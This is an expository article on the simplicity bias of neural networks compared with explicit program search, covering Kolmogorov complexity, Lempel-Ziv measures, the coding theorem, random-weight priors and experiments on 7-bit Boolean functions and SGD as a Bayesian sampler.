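# Simplicity bias of neural networks compared with explicit program search

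## What do "simple" and "program search" mean here?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning method to choose simple functions among those that fit the data. Researchers have studied it mostly in neural networks. These networks often have far more adjustable numbers than training examples, so they could reproduce the examples while getting almost everything else wrong, but they usually don't. Program search instead learns by generating pieces of computer code, running them on the data and keeping those that score best. Its designers can build in a preference for short code. Both methods can produce simple results, and much of the work of comparing them is determining whether those results are simple in the same sense.

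A function here is any rule that assigns an output to every input. A finite set of examples fixes the function's outputs only on the inputs in that set, so functions that fit the examples can still give different outputs elsewhere. To predict the output for a new input, a learner therefore needs a preference among these functions that does not come from the data. Any such preference is called an inductive bias. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, treats it as a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning algorithm has restrictive assumptions of this kind, which help in some circumstances and hurt in others.

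### Seven bits

The full problem already appears with inputs of seven bits, of which there are 2^7 = 128. A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to each input, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3.4 × 10^38. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) ran their main experiments on this system in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used it again in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* because it is small enough for direct measurements that are infeasible on image data.

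We can write such a function as a string of 128 bits by listing its outputs in ascending binary order of the inputs, from 0000000 to 1111111. The function that always outputs 0 becomes 128 zeros. "Copy the first bit" becomes 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, since the first bit is 0 in the first half of the list and 1 in the second. At the other extreme is a function whose 128 outputs are each chosen by a coin flip.

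If a learner sees 64 of the 128 rows, labelled by "copy the first bit", then 2^64 functions (about 1.8 × 10^19) fit what it has seen, because a function can give any output on the other 64 rows. Mingard and colleagues included a baseline learner that picks uniformly at random among the functions that fit, and it did no better than chance on the unseen rows.

By the "no free lunch" theorems, every method gets half of the unseen rows wrong on average across all 2^128 possible targets. Mingard, Rees and colleagues worked through the 7-bit case in the preprint of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023). A learner that beats chance on simple targets must do worse than chance on complex ones, but only slightly, because there are far more complex targets. A bias towards simplicity therefore helps overall only if the targets a learner meets tend to be simple.

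### Measuring simplicity in bits

The standard definition of "simple" comes from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K(f) for a function f, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Any program that prints the string and then stops is a valid description, as *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) explains. For the constant function "print 0 128 times" will do, and for "copy the first bit" something like "print 64 zeros, then 64 ones". The coin-flip table normally allows nothing better than a print instruction followed by the table itself, so its complexity is about 128 bits plus a little overhead. (The exact figures depend on the programming language, up to a constant that is the same for every string.)

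Description length generalizes this idea to any choice of code, and means the number of bits needed to write something down in a stated code or language. Any description that someone finds gives an upper bound on K, because the shortest program can be no longer than that description plus the instructions for decoding it.

No algorithm can compute K in general. A search that runs programs in order of length until one prints the string can get stuck, because some programs never stop and no general method can tell those from slow ones. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a way to estimate K by running the programs in turns, a few steps each, and lowering the estimate whenever a shorter one prints the string. The estimate never rises, but in general there is no way to confirm that it has reached K.

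Experiments therefore rely on stand-ins, most often Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, which measures how well a string compresses by reuse of repeated pieces. The method reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word at the first point where copying from further back no longer works. In "copy the first bit" the first word is a single 0. The second runs through the other 63 zeros, all of which one can copy from the zero before, and ends at the first 1. The remaining 63 ones make the third. Valle Pérez and colleagues count the words N in both reading directions and scale the average by the logarithm of the string's length n:

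LZ(x) = log2(n) × [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2

A string of only zeros or only ones scores log2(n) by convention. For n = 128, a constant function therefore scores 7, while "copy the first bit" scores 21. A table filled in by coin flips typically breaks into about twenty words and scores well over 100.

LZ complexity is an imperfect stand-in. A short program can generate a long run of the digits of π, but an LZ compressor can't distinguish them from random digits. The score also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which isn't a property of the function, although Valle Pérez and colleagues found the effect negligible for simple orderings such as the numerical one. They also tried other measures, including the size of a simplified Boolean formula for the function and the share of inputs where flipping one bit can change the answer. These measures correlated with LZ complexity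 and with each other, but they captured different regularities. Entropy is a much weaker measure because it depends only on the proportion of ones. The function "copy the first bit" outputs one for exactly half of its inputs, so it has the maximum entropy, and no table filled in by coin flips can score higher.

We can prove that almost all functions are complex by counting descriptions. There are 2^n binary strings of length n, so there are 2^k − 1 strings shorter than k bits. Each string, run as a program, prints at most one function, so fewer than 2^k functions have a description shorter than k bits in any language. For k = 20, that is at most about a million functions out of 3.4 × 10^38.

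*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) shows that at most 1% of n-bit strings have complexity below n − 7, so at least 99% of the 7-bit functions need 121 bits or more. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the same counting argument to show that more than three quarters of all strings have complexity within two bits of their length. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. That growth would outweigh a mild preference for simple functions, so a useful simplicity bias has to be exponentially strong.

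### Two ways to look for a function

A neural network is a fixed arithmetic formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For the 7-bit functions, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network that passes the seven bits through two layers of 40 units each to a single output, which thresholding turns into a 0 or a 1. It has about 2,000 weights, while the table for a 7-bit function has 128 rows. Training by gradient descent starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones on the training rows, and the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight shows which small change would reduce it. The algorithm changes all the weights at once and repeats the process, typically until the network gets every training row right. Stochastic gradient descent, the common variant, calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. The loss need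 not contain any term for simplicity. Training adjusts the weights, but what matters afterwards is the function they compute. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function that the network computes with it, and many settings can lead to the same function.

Program search works on code instead. Its most basic form, enumeration, tries the programs of a small language in order of length, shortest first, and stops at the first that fits. On the 7-bit example, it would reject "return 0" and soon reach "return the first bit". Enumeration always prefers shorter code, but each additional bit of length roughly doubles the number of candidates. Evolution by mutation starts from a pool of programs, alters them at random (swapping an operator, deleting a line), runs the results on the training rows and keeps the high scorers for the next round. It can reach programs far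 too long for enumeration, but any preference for short ones then has to come from the starting pool, the kinds of mutation, or a length penalty in the score. A language model can also propose programs after reading the task and, often, the best attempts so far. An interpreter runs these candidates and a scoring routine ranks them. Much of the inductive bias then comes from the proposal distribution, the probabilities that a search method will propose each program. The model will often propose code that resembles what people write, whether or not it is the shortest.

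Evolution can also search over networks. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) describes earlier work that evolved small networks because the scoring rule was not differentiable. Such a search still produces a network rather than code.

Both kinds of learner can be described with a Bayesian prior, which gives every function a probability before any data arrive. For a network, the natural prior is P(f), the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f. For program search, one can use the probability that a random program computes f. Solomonoff induction is the idealised version, in which a program's weight halves with each extra bit. If the learner must fit the data perfectly, the posterior assigns zero probability to every function that gets a training row wrong and scales up the rest until they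 sum to one. The remaining functions keep their relative probabilities, so any preference among them comes from the prior.

Suppose a prior gives "copy the first bit" a probability of 2^−20, about one in a million, and spreads the rest evenly over all other functions. After 64 rows, about 2^64 of those other functions still fit the data, with a combined prior probability of about 2^−64. "Copy the first bit" is then about 2^44 times as likely as all of them together. If the prior were instead even over all functions, 0 and 1 would remain equally likely on each unseen row, however many rows the learner had seen.

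Data often contain errors, and a perfect fit would then mean learning the errors too. The minimum description length (MDL) principle handles this by charging for both parts of the story. It selects the hypothesis H that minimises

|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the number of bits for the hypothesis and |D:H| the number of bits for the data D given the hypothesis. Take the full table of "copy the first bit" with three of its 128 outputs flipped, and say that the rule costs 20 bits to state. Seven bits give the number of exceptions and seven more locate each one, so the total is 20 + 7 + 21 = 48 bits. Writing out the whole table would take 128. A constant function is cheaper to state than the rule, but it is wrong on about half the rows, and correcting it costs about as much as the table. The rule wins, errors and all.

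These totals depend on the code used to describe hypotheses. The same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, so *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* warns that the procedure is in danger of becoming arbitrary. But the totals are computable, unlike K. Lan and colleagues note that MDL achieves this by describing hypotheses in a formalism less powerful than a full programming language.

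### Three things that can be simple

A network that has learned "copy the first bit" perfectly computes a simple input-output function, with an LZ score of 21. But writing out the network's 2,000 weights at 32 bits each takes about 64,000 bits, while the function's complete table fits in 128 bits.

That raw count probably overstates how much information the weights contain. Mingard and colleagues point to pruning studies in which networks performed equally well with less than a tenth of their original weights. Lan and colleagues measure the complexity of each weight separately. They write it as a fraction and encode the numerator and denominator in bits, with longer codes for larger integers. Under their scheme a weight of 1 takes 7 bits, 2/5 takes 13 and 387/1000 takes 41. The usual penalties on large weights don't capture this kind of complexity, since they penalize a weight of 1 more than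 a tiny fraction that takes many more bits to encode.

Simplicity can also be a property of the effective program, the algorithm that the trained network carries out, as distinct from its architecture and weights. One network might pass the first bit to the output. Another, with enough units, might recognise each of the 64 inputs that begin with 1 separately, like a lookup table. The two give identical answers on all 128 inputs, so no test of behaviour could tell them apart, but a person trying to understand them would find the first trivial and the second tedious.

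Code has the same three aspects, but they are more closely related because a program's text states its algorithm. One aspect can still be simple while another is complex. For example, a search may return forty lines for a rule that needs one, and a few lines can produce a computation that nobody can follow without running it.

A short program for f is a description of f, and so is a network's architecture together with weights that can be encoded in few bits, so either one proves that f is simple. But a simple function can also be computed by bloated code or by 64,000 bits of weights. Comparing networks with program search therefore requires distinguishing the simplicity of the function, of the code or weights that compute it, and of the algorithm they implement. The 7-bit network experiments measure the simplicity of the function, while a length penalty in program search applies to the written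 code. Whether anyone can inspect the result depends largely on the algorithm. Evidence that networks favour simple functions does not yet show that their weights have a short description, or that a reader could recover the algorithm from them.

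## Why would a network with random weights favour simple functions?

A network computes a function even before training, when its weights are random. In sampling experiments, random weights produce a small set of simple functions over and over, so the bias towards simple functions need not come entirely from training.

The parameter-function map sends a list of weights θ to a function f_θ. The prior P(f) is the probability that f_θ = f when we draw θ at random, for instance from independent Gaussians. P(f) is therefore the share of weight space that produces f, weighted by the chosen distribution. For image classification, f is the list of labels that the network gives to a fixed set of images.

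### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured P(f) on their small network for the 7-bit functions. Its units are ReLUs, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. They drew the weights between ten million and ten billion times, from Gaussian and uniform distributions of several widths, and counted how often each function came up. If all 2^128 functions had been equally likely, the chance of seeing even one function twice in ten billion draws would have been less than one in 10^18. But some functions came up very often, and the frequencies covered as many orders of magnitude as the sample could resolve. The choice of weight distribution made very little difference.

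When they ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the frequencies followed Zipf's law, in which probability falls in inverse proportion to rank r:

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln N), with N = 2^128

The formula has no adjustable parameters. Since ln N is about 89, it gives the top function a probability of about 1% and the tenth about 0.1%. Extended to the last rank, it implies that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude, but that figure is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws can't resolve probabilities below 10^−10 and almost all of the functions are less likely than that.

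For the comparison with complexity, they used 10^8 draws and left out functions that appeared only once, because the true probability of those functions could be far below 10^−8. All the high-probability functions had low LZ complexity, and the other complexity measures showed a similar pattern. They also tried a four-layer convolutional network (the standard design for images) on 1,000 pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection. They could not count repeats in this case, so they estimated the probability of each labelling with a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. Labellings that changed less often between neighbouring images again had higher probability.

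### From random programs to random weights

The theoretical argument starts with computer programs. Suppose we feed random bits to a universal machine, one that can run any program, and suppose no valid program is the beginning of another. A particular program of length l then comes up with probability 2^−l. The shortest program for an output x has length K(x), so x appears with probability at least 2^−K(x). Levin proved in 1974 that the longer programs for x add at most a constant factor:

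2^−K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+O(1))

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on x. This is the coding theorem. It makes simple outputs exponentially more likely than complex ones, and it pins the probability down from both sides.

A neural network finishes after a fixed number of steps whatever its weights, so it is not a universal machine and the theorem does not cover it. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) shows that the theorem's upper bound still holds for any computable map g from a finite set of inputs to a set of outputs. For a network, the inputs of g are weight settings and the outputs are whole functions.

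Their proof gives a recipe for describing x. First run g on every possible input and list each output with its probability. If g and the size n of the input space are already known, the instructions for this take a constant number of bits, however long the list gets. Then give every output on the list a code word, with shorter words for likelier outputs. A standard coding method achieves a length of about 1 − log2 P(x) bits, so a function that comes up once in 1,024 draws gets a word of 11 bits. The instructions plus the code word are a description of x, and the shortest description can't be longer than this one. Hence

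K(x | g, n) ≤ −log2 P(x) + O(1), or P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | g, n)+O(1))

where K(x | g, n) is the length of the shortest program for x when g and n come for free. In other words, a likely function must be simple because "the third most common function of this network" is already a short description of it.

That leaves a complexity relative to the map. If the map itself takes few bits to describe, compared with a typical output, then knowing it in advance saves little, and K(x | g, n) is close to plain K(x). The last step is practical. Dingle and colleagues replace the uncomputable K with a stand-in such as LZ complexity and let two constants absorb the errors:

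P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

The constants depend on the map but not on f. They estimate the slope a by dividing log2 of the number of possible outputs by the largest complexity of any of them. For the 7-bit functions this is 128 divided by roughly 140 to 150, so a little under 1. Only the earlier steps are proved, and this final version is an approximation that they test.

### When the argument applies

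Dingle and colleagues list five conditions. The map must be simple, have many more inputs than outputs, have many outputs, be nonlinear, and not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of π.

Networks meet the first condition because the procedure "read the weights, fill in the architecture, evaluate it on every input" is short. According to Valle Pérez and colleagues, the information needed to state it grows only logarithmically with the number of input bits n, while a typical function needs 2^n bits. Networks meet the second because they have far more weight settings than functions. Two thousand 32-bit weights have about 2^64,000 settings, but there are only 2^128 functions. The third and fourth conditions follow from how the network is built. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the fifth the least understood, and their evidence for it is that no function in their samples had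 both a high probability and a high LZ complexity.

The first condition matters most, as a counterexample shows. Dingle and colleagues filled a 32 × 32 matrix with random entries of +1 and −1, multiplied it by binary input vectors and thresholded the results to get 32-bit outputs. Over half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, so the map was strongly biased, but the favoured outputs were no simpler than the others. The map contains 1,024 arbitrary choices, far more information than any 32-bit output. Simplicity bias returned when they built matrices by shifting a single row along by one place each time, but only if that row was simple. The random matrix resembles a network layer with frozen weights. In the parameter-function map, the weights are the input rather than part of the map, so their randomness does not add to the map's complexity.

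The proof holds for large outputs, where constants no longer matter, but the experiment used small ones. A 7-bit function has a table of 128 bits, and in most languages a program that simulates a network would be longer than that, so the unknown constants could in principle make the bound uninformative. Dingle and colleagues acknowledge that it is perhaps surprising how well the bound works on small systems, and conjecture that it holds approximately even far outside the range where it can be proved. Their tests covered RNA folding, a model of the circadian clock and a financial trading model. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, a later paper on biological maps, adds protein structures, finite state machines and deep neural networks to the list of systems that show the pattern.

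### Why the slope has to be close to one

The bound concerns single functions. What a random draw typically produces also depends on how many functions there are at each level of complexity, and that number grows roughly as 2^K. If each function of complexity K has probability proportional to 2^(−aK), the whole level has a total weight proportional to

2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

At a = 1 the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total weight. Small departures from 1 have large effects, as a comparison of complexity 20 with complexity 120 shows:

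| Slope a | One simple function against one complex function | All complex functions against all simple functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2^110 times as likely | about 1/1,000 of the weight |
| 1 | 2^100 times as likely | equal weight |
| 0.9 | 2^90 times as likely | about 1,000 times the weight |
| 0.5 | 2^50 times as likely | about 10^15 times the weight |

With a = 0.5, each simple function is still a million billion times as likely as each complex one, but a random draw would almost never give a simple function. So a prior can be enormously biased towards simplicity yet useless for finding simple functions.

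In measurements on real networks, the lower probability of each complex function nearly cancels the greater number of complex functions. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, reports 10^8 random draws of a ten-layer network for the 7-bit functions. The total probability was nearly the same at each LZ complexity, whereas functions picked uniformly are concentrated at high complexity. A larger spread of initial weights shifts probability towards complex functions, and the next section uses this to test whether the bias matters for learning. The cancellation also explains Zipf's law. If there are about 2^K functions at least as simple as f, and simpler ones are likelier, then f has a rank of about 2^K and a probability of about 2^−K, so rank times probability is roughly constant.

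### A bias that can be proved

The derivation shows only that if some functions are much more likely than others, the likely ones are simple. Nothing so far proves that networks are biased at all. A uniform prior would also satisfy the bound, since 2^−128 is no larger than 2^−K for any function with K up to 128.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that a bias exists in the simplest case, a perceptron with no hidden layers. The perceptron multiplies each of its n input bits by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero. Let t be the number of inputs, out of 2^n, on which it outputs 1. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, then each value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has probability exactly 2^−n.

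The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and then their signs. The 2^n patterns of signs are equally likely, and each gives a different t, whatever the sizes. For example, with two weights, of size 1 and 2, the signs (−,−), (+,−), (−,+) and (+,+) make the perceptron output 1 on zero, one, two and three inputs respectively.

A uniform distribution over t favours individual functions with extreme values of t, because very few functions have them. With seven inputs, each value of t has probability 1/128. Only the all-zero table has t = 0, so its probability is 1/128. A perceptron can compute seven functions with t = 1, so their average probability is 1/896. Far more functions have t near 64, so each is much less likely on average. If functions were picked by coin flips, the all-zero table would have probability 2^−128.

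Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved a bias towards low entropy, meaning towards functions whose outputs are mostly 0 or mostly 1. This overlaps with a bias towards short descriptions but is not the same. A function with few ones has a fairly short description, because one can list the inputs that produce them. They show that a function with n input bits and t outputs equal to 1 needs fewer than 2n × min(t, 2^n − t) logical connectives. For n = 7, which gives 128 outputs, this limit is 14 at t = 1 but 896 at t = 64, which is too high to be of much use. "Copy the first bit" has t = 64 and the highest possible entropy, so the theorem gives no reason for it to be more likely than any other function with the same t.

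Among sampled functions with the same t, though, simpler ones were more likely. The seven most probable functions with t = 64 were those that copy a single input bit. They were also more probable than every function with t = 47, a class that contains no function as simple. This further bias towards short descriptions within each class has been observed but not proved. It was weaker for uniform weights than for Gaussian ones, while the proved bias is identical for both.

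For deeper networks they proved, in the limit of infinite width, that each additional ReLU layer lowers the average entropy or leaves it unchanged. If the units have small random offsets, this holds only once there are enough layers. The effect becomes a defect in very deep networks of this kind, where the two constant functions have almost all the probability, about half each. They found one exception to the low-entropy bias. If the inputs are coded as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, a perceptron always gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, so exactly half of its outputs are ones. This exception quickly disappears as layers are added.

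### Simple functions can still be rare

Levin's theorem bounds the probability from above and below, but the version for networks gives only the upper bound. This means that likely functions must be simple, but a simple function can still be unlikely. For example, a very short program can check whether the first two input bits differ, but no perceptron can compute this function, so its probability under random perceptron weights is exactly zero.

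*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) studies such cases in several maps, including a 7-input perceptron with three bits per weight. Many simple functions had probabilities far below the bound. The weight settings that produced them were unusually simple, and simple settings are scarce for the same reason that simple functions are, so these functions can't have much total probability. This explains how the bound can be close for most random draws but far off for most functions. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* treats having many simple but improbable outputs as a mark of simplicity bias, because this distinguishes these maps from universal machines.

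This is a serious limitation for learning, which requires a guarantee that the true rule's probability P(f) is not too small. The upper bound gives no such guarantee, so the true rule could be simple and still have a tiny P(f).

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, explain why a network with random weights would favour a particular kind of simple function. They start with an example that doesn't involve networks. Suppose all bit strings of length 100 are equally likely, and each is read as a program that stops at the first "END" marker. If a program takes 20 bits including the marker, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 of the strings run it and its probability is at least 2^−20. Choosing strings uniformly therefore strongly favours short programs, because they leave more bits unused. If we instead choose uniformly among the valid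 programs themselves, with nothing after the marker, the preference disappears.

In a network, the unused bits are the weights of units that have no effect on the output. Buzaglo and colleagues suppose that a narrow "teacher" network computes the target, and ask how often a wider "student" with random weights computes the same function. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. With one hidden layer, the student matches the teacher if some of its units copy the teacher's weights and the outgoing weight of every spare unit is zero. The incoming weights of the spare units can then be anything. For d inputs, a student with w hidden units and a teacher with w*, this gives

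P(teacher's function) ≥ Q^−(d × w* + w)

A teacher network with one hidden unit can compute "copy the first bit". A student with seven inputs and 40 hidden units has 320 weights. To match the teacher, the 7 input weights of one hidden unit and all 40 output weights must take particular values, and the other 273 weights are free. If each weight is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, a random student computes the function with probability at least 3^−47, or about 2^−75, which is far higher than the 2^−128 given by a uniform prior over functions. The true probability must be higher than this bound, because the calculation counts only one of the many arrangements of weights that work.

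They turn this into a guarantee about learning. Imagine drawing random networks until one fits all the training examples. A network equivalent to the teacher would turn up after about 1/p draws, where p is its probability, so the procedure in effect chooses among at most about 1/p candidates, fixed before it saw the data. By a standard result, the number of examples needed then grows with ln(1/p). To get an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

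[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

examples. For "copy the first bit", 10% error and 95% confidence, this comes to about 630, which is no help when only 128 different inputs exist. The result is more informative about how the requirement scales. In a plain network the cost of the spare units grows with the student's width multiplied by the teacher's. If each unit also has its own scaling factor, as in many practical designs, a single zero switches the unit off, and the student's width adds only a linear term.

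Nobody knows whether real tasks have such teachers. For ResNet50, an image classifier with 25% error on the ImageNet collection, Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would match the observed performance if a teacher existed with 5% of the network's width and about 159,000 weights. They can't check whether one exists, because training may fail to find such a narrow network even if it does. Their result also measures simplicity by the number of units needed, so it answers the objection only for functions that a small network can compute. The objection remains open for functions that have a short program but need a large network.

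### How much depends on the architecture

Most of these results concern fully connected ReLU networks, where the bias is robust. Mingard found that it barely changes with the spread of the initial weights in these networks, whereas networks of tanh units, which squash their summed input into the range from −1 to 1, can lose much of it. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues trace earlier reports of an apparently uniform prior in tanh-like networks to extreme settings of this spread. So random weights alone don't guarantee simplicity. *Neural Redshift* (2024), by Teney and colleagues, also examined random fully connected networks without any training set and, according to Buzaglo and colleagues' summary, found a bias towards simple functions on several measures.

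Depth matters less than one might expect once a network can express most functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared networks with zero to eight hidden layers. Complex functions became more common up to two layers, as the networks became able to compute them. With more layers, the distribution shifted back towards simple functions.

The thesis offers less direct evidence for other designs, including transformers (the architecture behind language models). Mingard sampled fully connected, convolutional, residual and graph networks and a transformer 10^8 times each, on sets of 20 or 100 inputs with two possible labels. Apart from the few most likely functions, the probabilities followed Zipf's law for every architecture. With 20 inputs there are only about a million labellings, so the sample covers almost the whole range that had to be extrapolated for the 7-bit functions. But Zipf's law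 describes only how unequal the probabilities are. The most likely functions differed between architectures, and a transformer could match a convolutional network's curve exactly while favouring different functions.

A toy model in the same thesis makes the link between weights and complexity explicit. Its network has one hidden layer, with first-layer weights limited to −1, 0 and 1. Each hidden unit tests a clause such as "bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off", and the output is 1 if any clause holds, up to an overall negation. This is an OR of ANDs, a logical formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Every setting of the weights corresponds to one such formula, apart from the order of the clauses, and each nonzero first-layer weight corresponds to one mention of an input bit. A function's DNF complexity is the smallest number of mentions needed to express it, which is 1 for "copy the first bit".

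With four input bits there are 65,536 functions, and 10^8 random draws produced all but 631 of them. Functions with low DNF complexity were generally far more common, and the constant functions were the most common of all. We can see why by following a single input. A random weight is compatible with a given input bit two times out of three, so a random clause over n bits accepts the input with probability (2/3)^n. The hidden layer has at least 2^(n−1) clauses, so on average at least (4/3)^n / 2 of them accept it. As n grows, almost every input satisfies some clause, so the output is almost always the same. DNF complexity doesn't fully predict how common a function is, since some functions were much rarer than others with the same score. The main example is parity, which tests whether the number of ones is odd and is discussed in a later section.

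In the toy model, weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of the weights, can add to the bias toward simple functions. When the only possible weights are −1, 0 and 1, the squared size is the number of nonzero weights, so the penalty increases with the length of the formula. Mingard derives that a penalty of strength λ multiplies the probability of each function that fits the data by roughly e^(−λ × DNF complexity), on top of the bias already in P(f). In experiments with seven input bits and a random-sampling form of training, the penalised network learned to copy a single bit perfectly from 64 examples, but the penalty helped little with targets whose shortest formula is long. The link between the penalty and formula length depends on the restricted weights. In an ordinary network, the penalty doesn't track description length.

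## Does training keep this bias, and does the bias explain generalisation?

Gradient descent, the method used to train networks, could favour quite different functions from those that random weights favour. Training must therefore roughly preserve the prior P(f) if the prior is to explain why trained networks generalise (do well on inputs outside the training set). The most direct way to check this is to train the same network many times and count how often it learns each function.

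### A million training runs

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared two probabilities. The Bayesian posterior P_B(f|S) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, given that they fit the training set S. P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), started from random weights, ends on f. They stopped each SGD run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors.

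Their main task was to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals. They used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and 10,000 training images. They identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, so about 10^30 different functions fit the training set. They trained the network a million times and counted how often each function came up.

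They could not estimate the Bayesian posterior by counting in the same way, because a random network would almost never fit 10,000 images, so they used the Gaussian process approximation. With squared error as the loss and −1 and +1 as the target outputs, this posterior has an exact formula, and they drew a million samples from it. For cross-entropy, the more common loss for classification, they needed a further approximation, and the match was somewhat less close.

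The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Bayesian posterior. Their probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. For comparison, the average function that fits the training data has a probability of about 10^−30. In total, 913 functions appeared in both samples and accounted for 97.7% of the probability for SGD and 99.96% for the Bayesian posterior. The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the Gaussian process misclassified 1.61%. Only about one in 10^25 of the functions that fit the training data makes three or fewer errors on the test images.

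The correlation also appeared for convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network trained on film reviews, and several variants of SGD. When Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, a standard refinement of convolutional networks, the most accurate function became more probable under both methods.

Their explanation is heuristic. P_B measures the volume of weight space that produces f, and P_SGD measures the set of starting points from which training reaches f. If the volumes for two functions differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, the sets of starting points will probably differ in the same direction, since any bias the optimiser adds is likely to be small by comparison. They do not expect P_B and P_SGD to match for an arbitrary learner.

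If this account is right, the match should weaken when the volumes are less unequal, and it did. With 20% of the training labels randomised, the trained networks had an error rate of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the probability for the trained networks. Training still found the functions that random sampling favours, but most runs ended at other functions.

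Training settings also affected the error on clean data. With the Adam optimiser, the error was 1.13% when each step used 32 images and 2.67% when it used 512. Quadrupling the learning rate with 512 images reduced the error to 2.14%. The Bayesian posterior has no batch size or learning rate, so it can't account for these differences.

The agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10^30 makes it seem. Errors on different test images were roughly independent, so a function's probability was close to a product of separate error rates. Agreement on whole functions therefore largely reflects both methods getting the same images wrong at similar rates. The comparison also covers only functions likely enough to appear in a sample. For the rest, Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that SGD follows the same pattern.

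### Weakening the bias on purpose

Even a perfect match between the two posteriors would not show that simplicity makes networks generalise, because some other property of the favoured functions might be responsible. A better test is to change the strength of the bias and see whether performance changes with it. Mingard and colleagues did this in their 2025 experiments with tanh networks, whose bias weakens as the spread of the initial weights grows. When the spread is large, most units saturate near −1 or +1, and small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

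Mingard and colleagues used networks with ten layers of 40 units to learn 7-bit functions. They varied the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8, trained each network to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random initialisations, for targets that ranged from simple to complex. They compared the networks with an unbiased learner, which picks at random among the functions that fit the training data and does no better than chance on the test inputs.

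On simple targets, networks with spread 8 generalised much worse than networks with spread 1. The function that a spread-1 network learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while spread-8 networks typically learned functions more complex than the target. The gap in generalisation narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both kinds of network generalised badly on very complex targets.

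### Why a factor of 10^25 is not enough

Nearly all draws from the spread-8 network give complex functions, even though its simplicity bias looks enormous. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the average probability is 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39, so each of these simple functions has a probability of only about 3 × 10^−14. A million of them together would come up about once in 30 million draws.

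Training data rule out most complex functions, but not those that match the target on the training rows and differ from it elsewhere. Consider the functions that differ from a simple target on exactly one of the 64 unseen rows. Specifying the exception takes about 7 bits. If the prior falls as 2^−K, each such function is 1/128 as likely as the target, and all 64 together are half as likely. If the prior falls only as 2^(−K/2), each is about 1/11 as likely, and together they outweigh the target by nearly six to one. Under this second prior, the functions with two exceptions together outweigh the target by about sixteen to one. The slope of one half is illustrative and was not measured on the spread-8 network. A prior can therefore give the target a higher probability than any other function and still lead the learner to a wrong function most of the time.

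In another test, this time with 100 training inputs, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function whose LZ complexity was above a set ceiling. As they raised the ceiling, the unbiased learner's error grew in proportion. The spread-1 network's error hardly changed once the ceiling was above the target's complexity, because the network rarely learned complex functions anyway. In 10,000 samples, all the spread-1 solutions had a complexity of about 70 or less, while all the spread-8 solutions were at about 70 or more.

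### Predicting what a trained network will learn

If training inherits the prior, one should be able to predict the outcome of training without running it. Averaged over training sets of m examples, Bayes' rule gives approximately

P(f|S) ∝ P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m

where ε(f) is the share of all inputs on which f disagrees with the target. The last factor is the chance that none of f's errors falls in the training set. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 5% of inputs survives about 4% of the time, and a function that is wrong on half of them survives about once in 2 × 10^19 times.

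Mingard and colleagues could not evaluate this for every function, so they grouped functions by complexity. They multiplied each level's total prior probability by the average survival chance of the five most accurate functions they had found at that level. They then compared this predicted distribution with the complexities that networks reached over 1,000 initialisations and training sets. The prediction reproduced the main trends for three targets, several training set sizes and both spreads. Using one function or fifty instead of five changed little.

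This is the best evidence in the paper because the prediction uses no information about gradient descent. The prior comes from untrained networks, and the survival chances come from the target. But it predicts only how complex the learned function will be. It also relies on the assumption, acknowledged in the paper, that a few accurate functions can represent all functions of the same complexity.

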